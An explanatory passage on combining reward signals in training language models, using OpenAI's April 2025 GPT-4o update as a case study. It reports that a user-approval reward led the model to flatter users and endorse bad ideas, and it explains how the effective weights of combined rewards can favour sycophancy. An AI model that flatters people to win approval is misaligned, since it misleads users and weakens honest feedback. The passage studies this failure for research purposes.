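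A developer can look for shared flaws before training. The policy could write a few hundred responses to each prompt in a set, and experts could take the responses with the highest total scores and rate them on every dimension. If the same responses fall short on all three dimensions, the scores share a flaw that changing their weights won't fix. If different responses fall short on different dimensions, combining the scores offers protection.

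### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a combined reward in a deployed system involved GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also encouraged flattery directly.

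This can happen without any fault in the main reward, because of the problem of effective weights described earlier. In a hypothetical case, if the main reward takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer and the new signal adds 0.7, the total favours flattery by 0.2 points, even though the main reward is as strict as before.

OpenAI's usual evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. A gold model trained on the same kind of user approval would probably have missed the sycophancy too.

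The incident is evidence that adding a useful signal can make a policy worse. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish the weights or a run without the new signal. It also doesn't show whether several scores from one reward model are safer or riskier than a single score, because the user ratings were a separate source of data and measured immediate approval, while a multi-dimensional reward model's scores come from one network and are supposed to measure distinct qualities. To test multi-dimensional scores, a developer would have to train the same policy with and without one of them, then compare the results on behaviours that none of the scores measures, including flattery.
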